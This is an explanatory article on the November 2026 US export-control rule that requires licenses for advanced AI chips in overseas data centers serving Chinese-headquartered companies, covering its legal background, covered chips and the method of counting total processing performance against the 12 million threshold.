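# The November 2026 US license requirement for AI chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies

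## What the rule changed, and why renting chips abroad had been allowed

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a regulation on the export of artificial intelligence (AI) chips. The bureau (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, BIS has progressively limited the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. The new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, covers chips that these companies rent in data centers in other countries and use over a network. The legal term for this is "remote access."

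The rule added the data-center license to the regulations in a new section, § 744.24. A supplier now needs this license from BIS to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data center abroad if it knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulations' measure of a chip's computing power. An operator whose chips are already in place also needs a license before it starts serving such a customer on that scale, and an operator that was doing so before the rule came out has 90 days to get one. BIS decides applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or posts to show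 users of online shops and social media.

The rule makes three other changes. It requires a license to send the same kinds of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on to someone who isn't allowed to have them. It gives foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and packagers, which assemble and test chips, fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls. It also removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration.

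BIS's reason is that a company with large amounts of computing power can train and run advanced AI models, which could help a military or an intelligence service develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. By that reasoning, it hardly matters whether the company owns the chips. Until November 2026, though, ownership and location mattered a great deal in US law because of how export controls work.

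### The terms of US export control

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) specify which goods, software and technology need a license, depending on the destination, user and use. BIS can grant a license, grant it with conditions, or refuse it. License exceptions let a supplier ship without applying for a license if the shipment meets stated conditions. The EAR still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. They also cover many chips made abroad using certain US technology, so BIS can regulate a chip made in a Taiwanese factory and owned by a Malaysian company.

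Three kinds of transaction can require a license. An export sends an item out of the United States, as when an American firm ships a server to Singapore. A reexport moves the item from one foreign country to another, as when the buyer in Singapore sends the server on to Malaysia. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or its use within one foreign country, as when the Malaysian owner sells the server to another company in Malaysia, or keeps it and puts it to a different use. A change of use is the least obvious of these because the server may never move, but the data-center license depends heavily on it.

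An item's classification number determines whether the regulations control it and how strictly. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The first digit gives the broad category (3 is electronics, 4 is computers), and the letter gives the kind of item: A for hardware, D for software, E for technology. Country Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Export controls treat Hong Kong, but not Macau, as part of China, so the rule names Macau separately. Below, "D:5 or Macau company" means a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever it does business.

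With these pieces BIS can write a control around a destination, a user or a use.

The new requirement for Malaysia and four other countries (the country license) is a destination control, which depends only on where the item is going. Such a control is simple to apply, because a shipping address is usually enough to start with, but it does not distinguish between a hospital and a front company in the same city.

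A control on a user depends on who will have the item. Since 2023, a supplier has needed a "headquarters license" to deliver advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, so that a Chinese firm cannot avoid the control by having its subsidiary in Singapore take delivery.

The data-center license requirement is a control on use, meaning that it depends on what someone will do with the item. Because a supplier cannot be certain how an item will be used, such controls normally apply when the supplier has "knowledge" of the use. The EAR define this term more broadly than ordinary speech does, covering both what a person actually knows and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will be so. A supplier who ignores clear warning signs can therefore have knowledge in the legal sense.

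### Why a rented chip escaped the controls

A Chinese company that wants to buy a few thousand of the best American AI chips for a data center in China needs a license because of both the destination and the user. The United States bars sales of the most advanced chips to China, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, loosened the bar by introducing case-by-case review of applications for chips of the class of Nvidia's H200. If the company buys through a subsidiary in Malaysia, it still needs a license because its headquarters are in China. Before the November rule, however, an unrelated Malaysian firm could buy the chips, keep them in its own building and sell the Chinese company time on them. Shipping the chips to Malaysia required no license in practice, and the user, in the sense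 of the party that had the chips, was Malaysian. The engineers in China sent in programs and data and received results.

Long before anyone rented chips to train large AI models, BIS had said whether this last step counts as an export. In an advisory opinion dated January 13, 2009, it replied to a company that had asked how the EAR applied to cloud computing and to "grid" computing, in which a customer runs programs on a loose group of computers in different places (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). The company had explained that it could not see what its customers were running. Together, the answers to its five questions give a fairly complete account of what a computing provider did and did not have to worry about.

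The central answer was that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user. But if the provider also sends the customer controlled software, that is an export, and unpublished manuals or technical advice on how to use the system can count as controlled technology.

BIS also concluded that when a customer takes away the data produced by the computing, the provider is not the exporter of those data, because the customer is the one who benefits. This matters more now than it did in 2009 because a trained AI model is data of this kind. It is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that the computation produces and the customer can download. By the letter's reasoning, a provider did not become an exporter by renting out the computing, or when the customer took away the result.

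The provider also did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. BIS reasoned that if the regulations do not cover the service, they impose no duty to check who is buying it. The new data-center license requirement, by contrast, depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

The letter contained two limits. First, a US person may not knowingly give direct help to certain missile programs, or to chemical or biological weapons programs, and this covers services as well as goods. A cloud provider who knew that a customer was designing missiles in a listed country would have needed a license, even though the computing was otherwise uncontrolled. Second, a license exception for computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines "either physically or computationally". So the EAR already restricted access over a network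 in 2009, as a condition on shipping the hardware. BIS decided that the condition could not sensibly apply to a cloud in which a job may run on many machines at once and nobody can tell which user reached which machine.

In 2014 a second letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), applied the same reasoning to software. A company wanted to let customers use programs on its servers without downloading them. BIS replied that this is not an export of software, because the customer sends data in and gets processed data back. It found no basis for requiring a license, even where the users were certain foreign governments and the program contained controlled encryption. DeButts (2014), in a law firm's commentary, counted this as the third BIS opinion on cloud services and thought it completed the agency's guidance on them. People often cite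 the 2009 and 2014 letters together to show that renting out computing power is not an export, but that finding comes from the 2009 letter, and the 2014 letter restates it to support a conclusion about software.

These were short replies to companies about particular facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. Still, the industry had good reason to rely on them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, states without qualification that before November 2026 US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to places where sending the chips would have required a license. The rule may cast some doubt on that. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "significant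 but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centers that served D:5 or Macau companies. Operators that had such customers therefore cannot assume that BIS shares Wiley's reading.

Chinese companies did use the opening. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the example of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, some of them in Malaysia. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself, which was illegal before the rule and still is. The 2009 letter covered only the renting. The rule gives data centers already serving D:5 or Macau companies above the threshold a 90-day transition. This is indirect evidence that Megaspeed was not alone, since BIS would have had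 little reason to include a transition if it believed there were no such data centers. Neither the transition nor the Megaspeed example shows how much computing power Chinese companies were renting in total, which is much harder to establish.

### Attempts to close the gap

The US government has broadly two ways to control rented chips. It can regulate the service, so that logging in from Shanghai requires permission, just as shipping a chip there does. Or it can regulate only the chip, by attaching conditions to its delivery, which is the approach it tried first.

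The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on January 15, 2025, would have required a license for advanced chips nearly everywhere, with treatment that varied by tier of country. Chips for a data center in Malaysia would have come under the scheme whoever the data center's customers were, giving the government an opportunity to ask about those customers. The rule would also have controlled the weights of certain advanced AI models under a new classification number, 4E091, putting trained models on the control list for the first time.

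None of this came into operation. Industry objected, as did US partners and allies, many of whose companies would have needed licenses for the first time. In May 2025 BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. But the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some codified older BIS guidance.

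The November 2026 rule ends that uncertainty by removing the worldwide license requirement, several license exceptions and the control on model weights. BIS kept a license exception for certain chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the provision that brings foreign-made advanced chips under the EAR. That worldwide reach matters a good deal for the data-center license, because a control on chips in foreign data centers would be weak if it covered only chips made in the United States. Removing 4E091, the classification for model weights, leaves a smaller gap. BIS now controls the delivery of the chips that a D:5 or Macau company might use to train a model abroad, but it no longer has a classification for the weights the company would bring home.

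When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, it also issued guidance on cloud providers. BIS warned that a supplier might need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign provider if the supplier had knowledge that the provider would use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence purposes. A provider that switched chips it already had to such a use might also need a license. The guidance applied existing controls and, much like the 2009 letter, left computing unrestricted unless a company knew that it would help a weapons program. A supplier who had heard only that a Chinese internet company wanted to train a chatbot did not have that knowledge.

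Like the 2025 guidance, the new rule depends on what the recipient will do with the chips, but it no longer requires a military purpose. A license is needed if the chips will provide large amounts of computing power to a D:5 or Macau company, unless that computing power is for a recommender system. As a result, the government doesn't have to show what a model is for, and many more ordinary commercial deals need a license.

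Congress meanwhile worked on the other approach, regulating the service. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the *Remote Access Security Act* on April 7, 2025, arguing that physical export controls miss remote access and let China "access our tech through the cloud". The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. That statute gives the government power over exports, reexports, in-country transfers and certain activities of American persons. The bill would add power over "the remote access of items" by foreign persons and extend the statute's provisions on licensing, enforcement and penalties to cover it.

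Under the bill, remote access means that a foreign person uses a network connection to reach an item under US jurisdiction from a different location than the item's. The Secretary of Commerce must also have determined that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers purposeful, knowing, reckless and negligent access, which is a lower bar than the "knowledge" that the data-center license requirement depends on, but the bill does not change the standard for criminal guilt. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

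The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill-tracking page. It used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate then referred the bill to its Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, where another tracker, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still listed it in August 2026. Senator David McCormick of Pennsylvania introduced a Senate bill of the same name on December 17, 2025, and WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it in the same committee. Both bills lapse if they have not become law when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

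BIS has therefore acted without the power that the House voted to give it, which explains why the rule regulates the chips instead of declaring that renting them out is an export. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer chips in-country if they will serve D:5 or Macau companies. If the chips are already in place, switching them from other customers to these companies is a change of use, and hence an in-country transfer. As Wiley's alert observes, the rule does not, on its face, entirely upend the 2009 position but greatly narrows it. A provider can still hold that its service is not an export, but it needs the license for the chips anyway.

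Because the rule regulates rentals only indirectly, it does not cover chips in the United States. A chip that an American company installs in Virginia is not exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so renting it to a Chinese customer over the network involves none of the three transactions. The House bill would let the government regulate such rentals, as well as amounts of computing power below the threshold. The rule makes the bill unnecessary only if those cases do not matter.

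### How the rule appeared, and who wrote it

Companies had expected a rule like this for some time. Before its release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule was nearly finished, citing two people familiar with the process. The article suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in a press release dated Sunday, November 15, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The government filed the text for public inspection on Monday, November 16, the date most press accounts give for the rule. BIS had tied the effective date to publication, so the rule took effect on Thursday, November 19, when it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The Associated Press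 had reported on Monday that the rule had taken effect immediately. The three-day difference could matter to a shipment that left in between.

The rule is an interim final rule, so it takes effect before BIS considers public comments. The comment period runs for 60 days, to January 19, 2027, after which BIS may amend the rule. Companies are already deciding what changes to ask for. The law firm Morrison Foerster highlights two points worth raising, the threshold and the way the rule adds up computing power across several sites.

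BIS said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's staff for foreign and security policy. Agencies routinely consult each other on export controls, but they do not usually announce that another part of the government wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

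BIS did not explain the phrase, which can be read as giving credit or as declining responsibility. The events of the preceding week lend some support to the second reading. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said publicly that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, which put Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick under pressure. The Information attributes more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China to the ties between Nvidia's chief executive at the time and a former head of Megaspeed. That figure covers chips sold, not computing power rented. On the day of the filing, President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments. According to ABC News, he suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added, "I understand both sides of it." He left the same day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third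 time that year.

The dispute over who wrote the rule changes little for a company that has to comply. BIS issued the rule, the new section is part of the EAR, and the officials it lists for questions work at BIS. The authorship could affect what happens next, such as how readily BIS amends a text that it says others wrote. The President's national security adviser could also have a part in adding countries to the five that now need a license, because the rule lets the Secretary of Commerce add them in consultation with either the adviser or the Secretary of State.

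China hawks in Congress at first welcomed the rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called the rule an important step and said that China had been using such loopholes "for years".

### Why the text refers to "Super Intelligence"

The rule almost never uses the term "artificial intelligence". BIS refers instead to "advanced Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" and "advanced SI models", and explains why in a footnote. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term in official documents and communications.

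The footnote makes "SI" a substitute for "AI", and the rule covers the same chips that earlier BIS rules called advanced computing items. It is not limited to chips for "superintelligence" in the usual technical sense of a system far more capable than any human. The term had no legal definition when the rule came out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the President had given his science adviser 60 days to draft one, a period that ended nine days after the rule took effect. The rule still uses "AI" mainly when referring to the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was abolishing.

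## Which chips and transactions need the data-center license

Suppose that a company in Taiwan sells several thousand AI servers to a data-center operator in Malaysia, and that the operator means to rent most of them to a Chinese internet company. Under § 744.24, the seller needs the data-center license if six things are true:

1. The seller is exporting or reexporting an item, or transferring it within a foreign country.
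2. The item is one of the covered chips and servers, or software or technology that goes with them.
3. The seller has knowledge of the intended use at the time of the transaction.
4. That use is in a data center.
5. The data center will give direct or indirect access to a significant amount of computing power (more than 12 million TPP).
6. The access is "to or for" a D:5 or Macau company.

The sale in the example is a reexport, from Taiwan to Malaysia, and it meets the other conditions too if the seller knows of the operator's plans. It also needs a country license because the servers are going to Malaysia. If the operator rents the servers to Malaysian banks, the sale doesn't meet the sixth condition and doesn't need the data-center license. If the Chinese company buys the servers itself for its own building in Malaysia, the sale needs the older headquarters license, even for a small order.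 In the text of that older control, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China with premises elsewhere. The new license requirement also covers a provider that has Chinese customers but no Chinese owner.

None of the six conditions mentions AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it is restricting computing power at a level that "can be used for training or running" advanced models. The requirement would therefore also cover a Chinese film studio that rented the same chips to render animation. The customer's use of the computing power matters only for the recommender exemption.

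### The covered chips and servers

According to Morrison Foerster, the covered items are those in classifications 3A090 (except 3A090.c) and 4A090, the related ".z" paragraphs, and associated software and technology. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without the density measure, a buyer could get around a limit on TPP per chip by ordering a larger number of small, efficient chips.

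The limits below are those that the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2025) gives for the two grades of chip.

| Classification | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | Chips with TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | Nvidia A100, A800, H100, H800, H200, B200 and L40S; AMD MI325X |
| 3A090.b | Chips with TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Nvidia L40 |
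| 4A090 | Computers and circuit boards that contain such chips | Nvidia DGX and HGX systems, unless a .z paragraph applies |
| .z paragraphs, such as 5A002.z and 5A992.z | Products that belong under another classification but contain such chips | Servers with built-in encryption |
| Associated software and technology | Controlled programs and know-how for the items above | Encryption software under 5D002.z |

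This list includes older chips, such as the A100, which dates from 2020. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers to stay within the limits BIS set in 2022, but BIS changed those limits in 2023. An earlier note by Han Kun (2024) lists both chips, along with the L40 and L40S, among those the change affected.

A chip doesn't have to be especially powerful to need the license, either. The L40, a card for graphics and for running trained models, has a TPP of about 2,900 going by Nvidia's published speeds, less than a fifth of an H100's. It still falls under 3A090.b, a grade that BIS regards as capable of training large AI models, according to Han Kun. In this respect, the data-center license is broader than the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license would have been. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains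 that the worldwide license applied to 3A090.a chips and products containing them.

Most gaming cards are outside 3A090, because it excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centers. The H20, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density just under 3, so it narrowly fails both tests for 3A090.b. BIS told Nvidia in 2025 that it needed a license to ship the H20 to China, but that separate instruction did not add the chip to this list. A foreign data center that uses only H20s could apparently serve Chinese companies without the data-center license.

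The exception for 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. Memory cannot run a model on its own, and a supplier that ships only the stacks doesn't need the data-center license, although other controls on them still apply. Memory built into a finished AI chip counts as part of that chip.

The .z paragraphs exist because a product can have only one classification. Many servers encrypt data, and the regulations have long put encryption products in category 5. Without the .z paragraphs, a server full of H100s might have the same classification as ordinary network equipment. The letter z shows that the server contains a controlled AI chip. For the headquarters license, BIS lists nine .z classifications, including electronic components (3A001.z), computers (4A003.z) and encryption software (5D002.z and 5D992.z). A supplier who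 checks an invoice only for 3A090 and 4A090 could miss a covered server.

### How US law reaches servers made elsewhere

A Taiwanese factory makes most of the chips in the table, and other companies assemble them into servers in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere. BIS can require a license only for items "subject to the EAR", which include items that are in the United States or originally came from there. For foreign-made goods, BIS relies on other provisions, which Han Kun describes as pulling these goods back under US control.

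The most important of them here is the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, in § 734.9(h). It makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if the item passes both a product test and a destination test. To pass the product test, the item must have the performance of a covered chip or contain one, and it must be the "direct product" of certain US technology or software. A chip counts as a direct product if its makers used that technology to produce it or made it in a plant whose essential equipment is itself the product of US technology. Almost all advanced chips count, because chip factories everywhere depend on American machines and design software.

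The destination test was the weak point before 2025, when § 734.9(h) covered shipments to China and other countries of concern, but shipments to anywhere else only if a D:5 or Macau company was a party to the transaction. In a note to the provision, BIS listed the purchaser, an intermediate or ultimate consignee (a firm that receives the goods), and the end-user as examples of parties. A company that rents computing time does not buy the chip or take delivery of it, and by the reasoning of the 2009 letter on cloud computing, it was arguably not the chip's end-user either. So a Taiwanese server on its way to a Malaysian operator could have been outside the EAR, in which case a license requirement for its use would not have applied.

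The AI Diffusion Rule extended the destination test worldwide, and BIS has kept that extension. A supplier in Taiwan may therefore need the data-center license even if neither the chips nor the servers ever passed through the United States.

The second change concerns US-made parts in foreign products. Under the "de minimis" allowance, a foreign product is normally not subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up no more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. For example, if a German firm builds a $1 million computing system with $200,000 of controlled American chips, the US share is 20 percent, so the firm could ordinarily resell the system abroad without BIS's permission.

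This allowance does not apply to the data-center license. Morrison Foerster calls the result a "see-through" provision, because the control still applies to the American chips after the German firm has built them into its system. Anyone who resells or transfers the system loses the allowance when there is knowledge of the prohibited use "at any point in the supply chain." That phrase could cause problems for a reseller who has no such knowledge but whose supplier or customer does. The reseller would still have a defense, because the license requirement depends on the knowledge of the person making the transaction, but it could not rely on the low US content alone.

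### Access "to or for" a Chinese company

In the simplest case, the data center contracts directly with the Chinese company, which logs in and runs its programs. Access is "indirect" when there is an intermediary between them. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, notes that the restriction applies when a Chinese company gets the computing power through a third party. If a Malaysian operator rents its servers to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a company in Shenzhen, the operator's contract is with a Singaporean firm, but the access still goes to a Chinese one.

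The license requirement covers access "for" a Chinese company, even if that company never uses the machines itself. *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に 中国系企業に計算力を貸す海外拠点は許可制* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news article based on the full rule, gives the clearest account: access counts as being for a D:5 or Macau company if the supplier knows that a customer from elsewhere is training an AI model for that company, taking part in the training, or providing it with a model. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the requirement by hiring a Singaporean firm to train a model and send it back.

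A data center with no Chinese customers and no traffic from China can still need a license because of work that one of its customers does under contract. Most press reports describe a much narrower situation, in which Chinese engineers log in to foreign servers.

A company's headquarters matters more than where its employees work. A German carmaker does not become a D:5 company by employing engineers in Shanghai, but a Chinese company's research office in London does count because its parent is in China. BIS refers to "an entity" in its detailed explanation and to "companies" in its summary. The broader word, "entity", would also cover a Chinese university or state laboratory.

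BIS had used conditions on remote access before November, on a smaller scale. The January 2026 policy (Federal Register, 2026) lets BIS approve some sales of advanced chips to China itself. One condition is that the recipient screen its customers and prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. That condition applies to a buyer who is already applying for a license, whereas under § 744.24 the remote customer can be the reason a license is required.

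### When a data center changes its customers

The Taiwanese seller has to judge the intended use when it ships the chips. If the Malaysian operator has only Malaysian banks as customers at that time, and nothing suggests otherwise, the seller needs no data-center license. What the operator does two years later does not make the original sale illegal.

The operator may have to apply for a license itself two years later, however, if the banks leave and a Chinese internet company takes over their capacity. This change of use is an in-country transfer even though the servers stay in the same racks. The license obligation falls on what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". This applies even if that party took no part in the original sale, such as a firm that bought its servers secondhand from another Malaysian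 company and has never dealt with an American one.

The change can be more gradual than one customer replacing another. Morrison Foerster describes the control as applying to a move from a permitted use to providing access above the threshold. A data center might lawfully serve a Chinese company on a few hundred chips, then add capacity each quarter as that customer grows. The operator needs the license before the total passes 12 million TPP, but a sales department that handles each expansion as a routine order could easily overlook the requirement.

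When several companies share one site, it is harder to tell which of them should apply for the license. In a common arrangement, one company owns the building and supplies the power, another owns the servers, and a cloud company leases the servers and finds the customers. BIS's wording could fit any of them. The server owner has the most obvious duty, since 日本時事新聞 reports that the requirement extends to people who hold the chips even if they had no role in the first export. But the cloud company decides whether to take on a Chinese customer, and it may be the only one that knows who the customer is. If it doesn't tell the others, they may lack the knowledge that triggers their own obligation. A sensible contract would specify which company applies for the license and forbid the cloud company from taking on such customers before BIS grants it. Contracts signed before November 2026 are unlikely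 to include these terms.

If a Chinese group buys a Malaysian customer of the data center, the customer's ultimate parent is now in China, so its access becomes access for a D:5 company even if the chips, programs and users stay the same. It is less clear whether anyone has "transferred" the chips on the day of the takeover, because the operator did nothing. BIS wants to stop companies from using reorganizations to escape the control, so an operator would be unwise to assume that it can carry on as before.

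### Data centers inside the United States

The data-center license is for moving the chips or changing their use. A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia without anyone needing the license, since the rental involves none of the three transactions. 日本時事新聞 wrongly concludes that the rule requires a license for supplying computing power itself, just as for an export. Under that reading, the location of the data center would hardly matter, and the Virginia rental would be covered.

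It is somewhat unclear whether the license requirement covers data centers in the United States. In its detailed explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the requirement to items for use in data centers "wherever located", which taken alone would include American ones. Elsewhere BIS refers to "overseas data centers", and its press release describes the target as arrangements involving data centers "in third countries".

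The difference usually has no effect, but it could matter for a chip that travels from Taiwan to a plant in Mexico, where workers build it into a server for a data center in Virginia. The shipment from Taiwan to Mexico is a reexport. If the chip supplier knows that the Virginia data center will provide large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, that shipment seems to meet all six conditions. Shipping the finished server from Mexico to Virginia is an import, which needs no export license. Read literally, the rule could require a supplier to get a license to send parts through Mexico for a service that is lawful in Virginia.

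BIS probably did not intend the literal reading, given the references to overseas data centers and third countries. That reading would also make the license requirement depend on where a company assembles its servers, which has no bearing on who uses them. Still, a supplier with a known Chinese end customer has good reason to ask BIS before relying on the narrower interpretation.

### Using a finished model

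Many companies use AI without renting chips. They pay an AI developer to use its model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send questions to the model and receive answers. The model runs on the developer's chips, which the customer does not control and cannot use for anything else. It is not obvious whether a Chinese company that uses a model this way has "access" to computing power.

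The reasoning of BIS's 2014 letter on hosted software fits AI models offered through an API well, so using one is not in itself an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Wiley alert, adds the condition that foreign users receive no code, license key or controlled technology. The data-center license does not apply if the model runs on chips in the United States, but if the developer serves it from Malaysia or Japan, the license applies to the chips there.

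The license requirement fairly clearly applies when a Chinese company rents foreign chips to run its own finished model, because the company has access to computing power even if it does no training. BIS mentions running models as well as training them, and the recommender exemption would be unnecessary if the license covered only training. 日本時事新聞 reports that this exemption excludes systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software, so a Chinese chatbot company cannot use it. A foreign developer that adapts its model to a Chinese customer's data is probably covered too, because it is training a model for that customer.

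It is harder to tell whether the license requirement applies when a Chinese company is an ordinary API customer, sharing a standard model with thousands of others. The requirement includes customers that provide a model for a D:5 or Macau company, which could describe an AI developer that rents a foreign data center and sells API access to a Chinese company. The Chinese company also benefits from the computing, and "indirect access" is broad enough to describe that. But providing a model for a company might mean only building or handing over a model at its request. BIS also says in its summary that it wants to hinder Chinese companies from using advanced chips "to train advanced SI models", which an API customer doesn't do by sending questions to a finished model.

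The second reading seems to fit the rule's purpose better, but the phrase about providing a model leaves room for doubt. Most cases will fall below the threshold if only the computing done for Chinese customers counts toward it. A Chinese company that uses an API for customer service will use far less than 12 million TPP. A company that reserves thousands of a developer's chips in Malaysia for its own queries might reach that level, and its use of the API would then differ little from renting the data center.

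## Measuring computing power against the threshold

To find out whether a customer's rental passes 12 million TPP, an operator starts from the chip maker's data sheet. The measure dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that brought the A800 and H800 under control. The limits of 2022 had also depended on how fast a chip exchanges data with its neighbors, a connection that Nvidia had slowed in those two chips. BIS dropped the connection test and kept a measure of arithmetic speed:

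TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Training or running a neural network consists mostly of these steps. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, the score can be calculated by multiplying the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits.

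Most AI chips work at several bit lengths, and the one that gives the highest score counts. The score uses the chip's theoretical peak speed, which real programs don't reach. This must be the speed without "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip half the multiplications when half of a model's numbers are zeros in a regular pattern. Data sheets often give the speed with sparsity because it is usually twice as high.

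For the standard server version of the H100, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, with sparsity. Without sparsity the figure is half that, 1,979, and multiplying it by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. At 64 bits the score is only about 4,300, so it doesn't affect the TPP. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so the 758th chip takes a customer over the threshold. An operator who forgot to remove the sparsity would wrongly put the limit at 379 chips.

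The table applies the same method to other chips, using their makers' published speeds.

| Chip | Speed without sparsity (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and H800 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 at 8 bits | about 20,900 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | about 36,000 | 334 |
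| Nvidia B300 | 15,000 at 4 bits | about 60,000 | 201 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35,000 or 50,000 at 4 bits | 140,000 or 200,000 | 86 or 61 |

These counts can vary slightly by server. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 40,000 TPP in its GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each. At that rating, it takes 301 chips to reach the limit.

Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, is harder to measure because Nvidia publishes two 4-bit speeds, a lower one for training models and a higher one for running them. Nvidia attributes the higher speed to circuits that compress data during the computation. If that compression is a form of sparsity, only the lower speed counts. A single rack of 72 Rubin chips comes to 14.4 million TPP at the higher speed, which exceeds the threshold, and 10.1 million at the lower speed, which does not. Until BIS or Nvidia clarifies this, an operator renting a whole rack to a Chinese company would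 be safer using the higher figure. Two racks exceed the threshold at either speed. With the previous generations, it takes five racks of GB200s or three of GB300s.

An operator with several types of chips adds up the scores of all of them. Aggregate TPP is described this way in instructions for license applicants carried in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that reprints trade regulations. For example, 400 H100s and 200 B200s total about 13.5 million TPP, although neither group passes the threshold alone.

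TPP leaves out memory, which matters a good deal for running large models because the processor often has to wait for data. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but moves data to and from memory about 40 percent faster. BIS's January 2026 policy on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, limits both a chip's TPP (to less than 21,000) and its memory speed. But for the data-center license, 758 H200s count the same as 758 H100s, even though the H200s can serve more users.

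### What 12 million TPP can do

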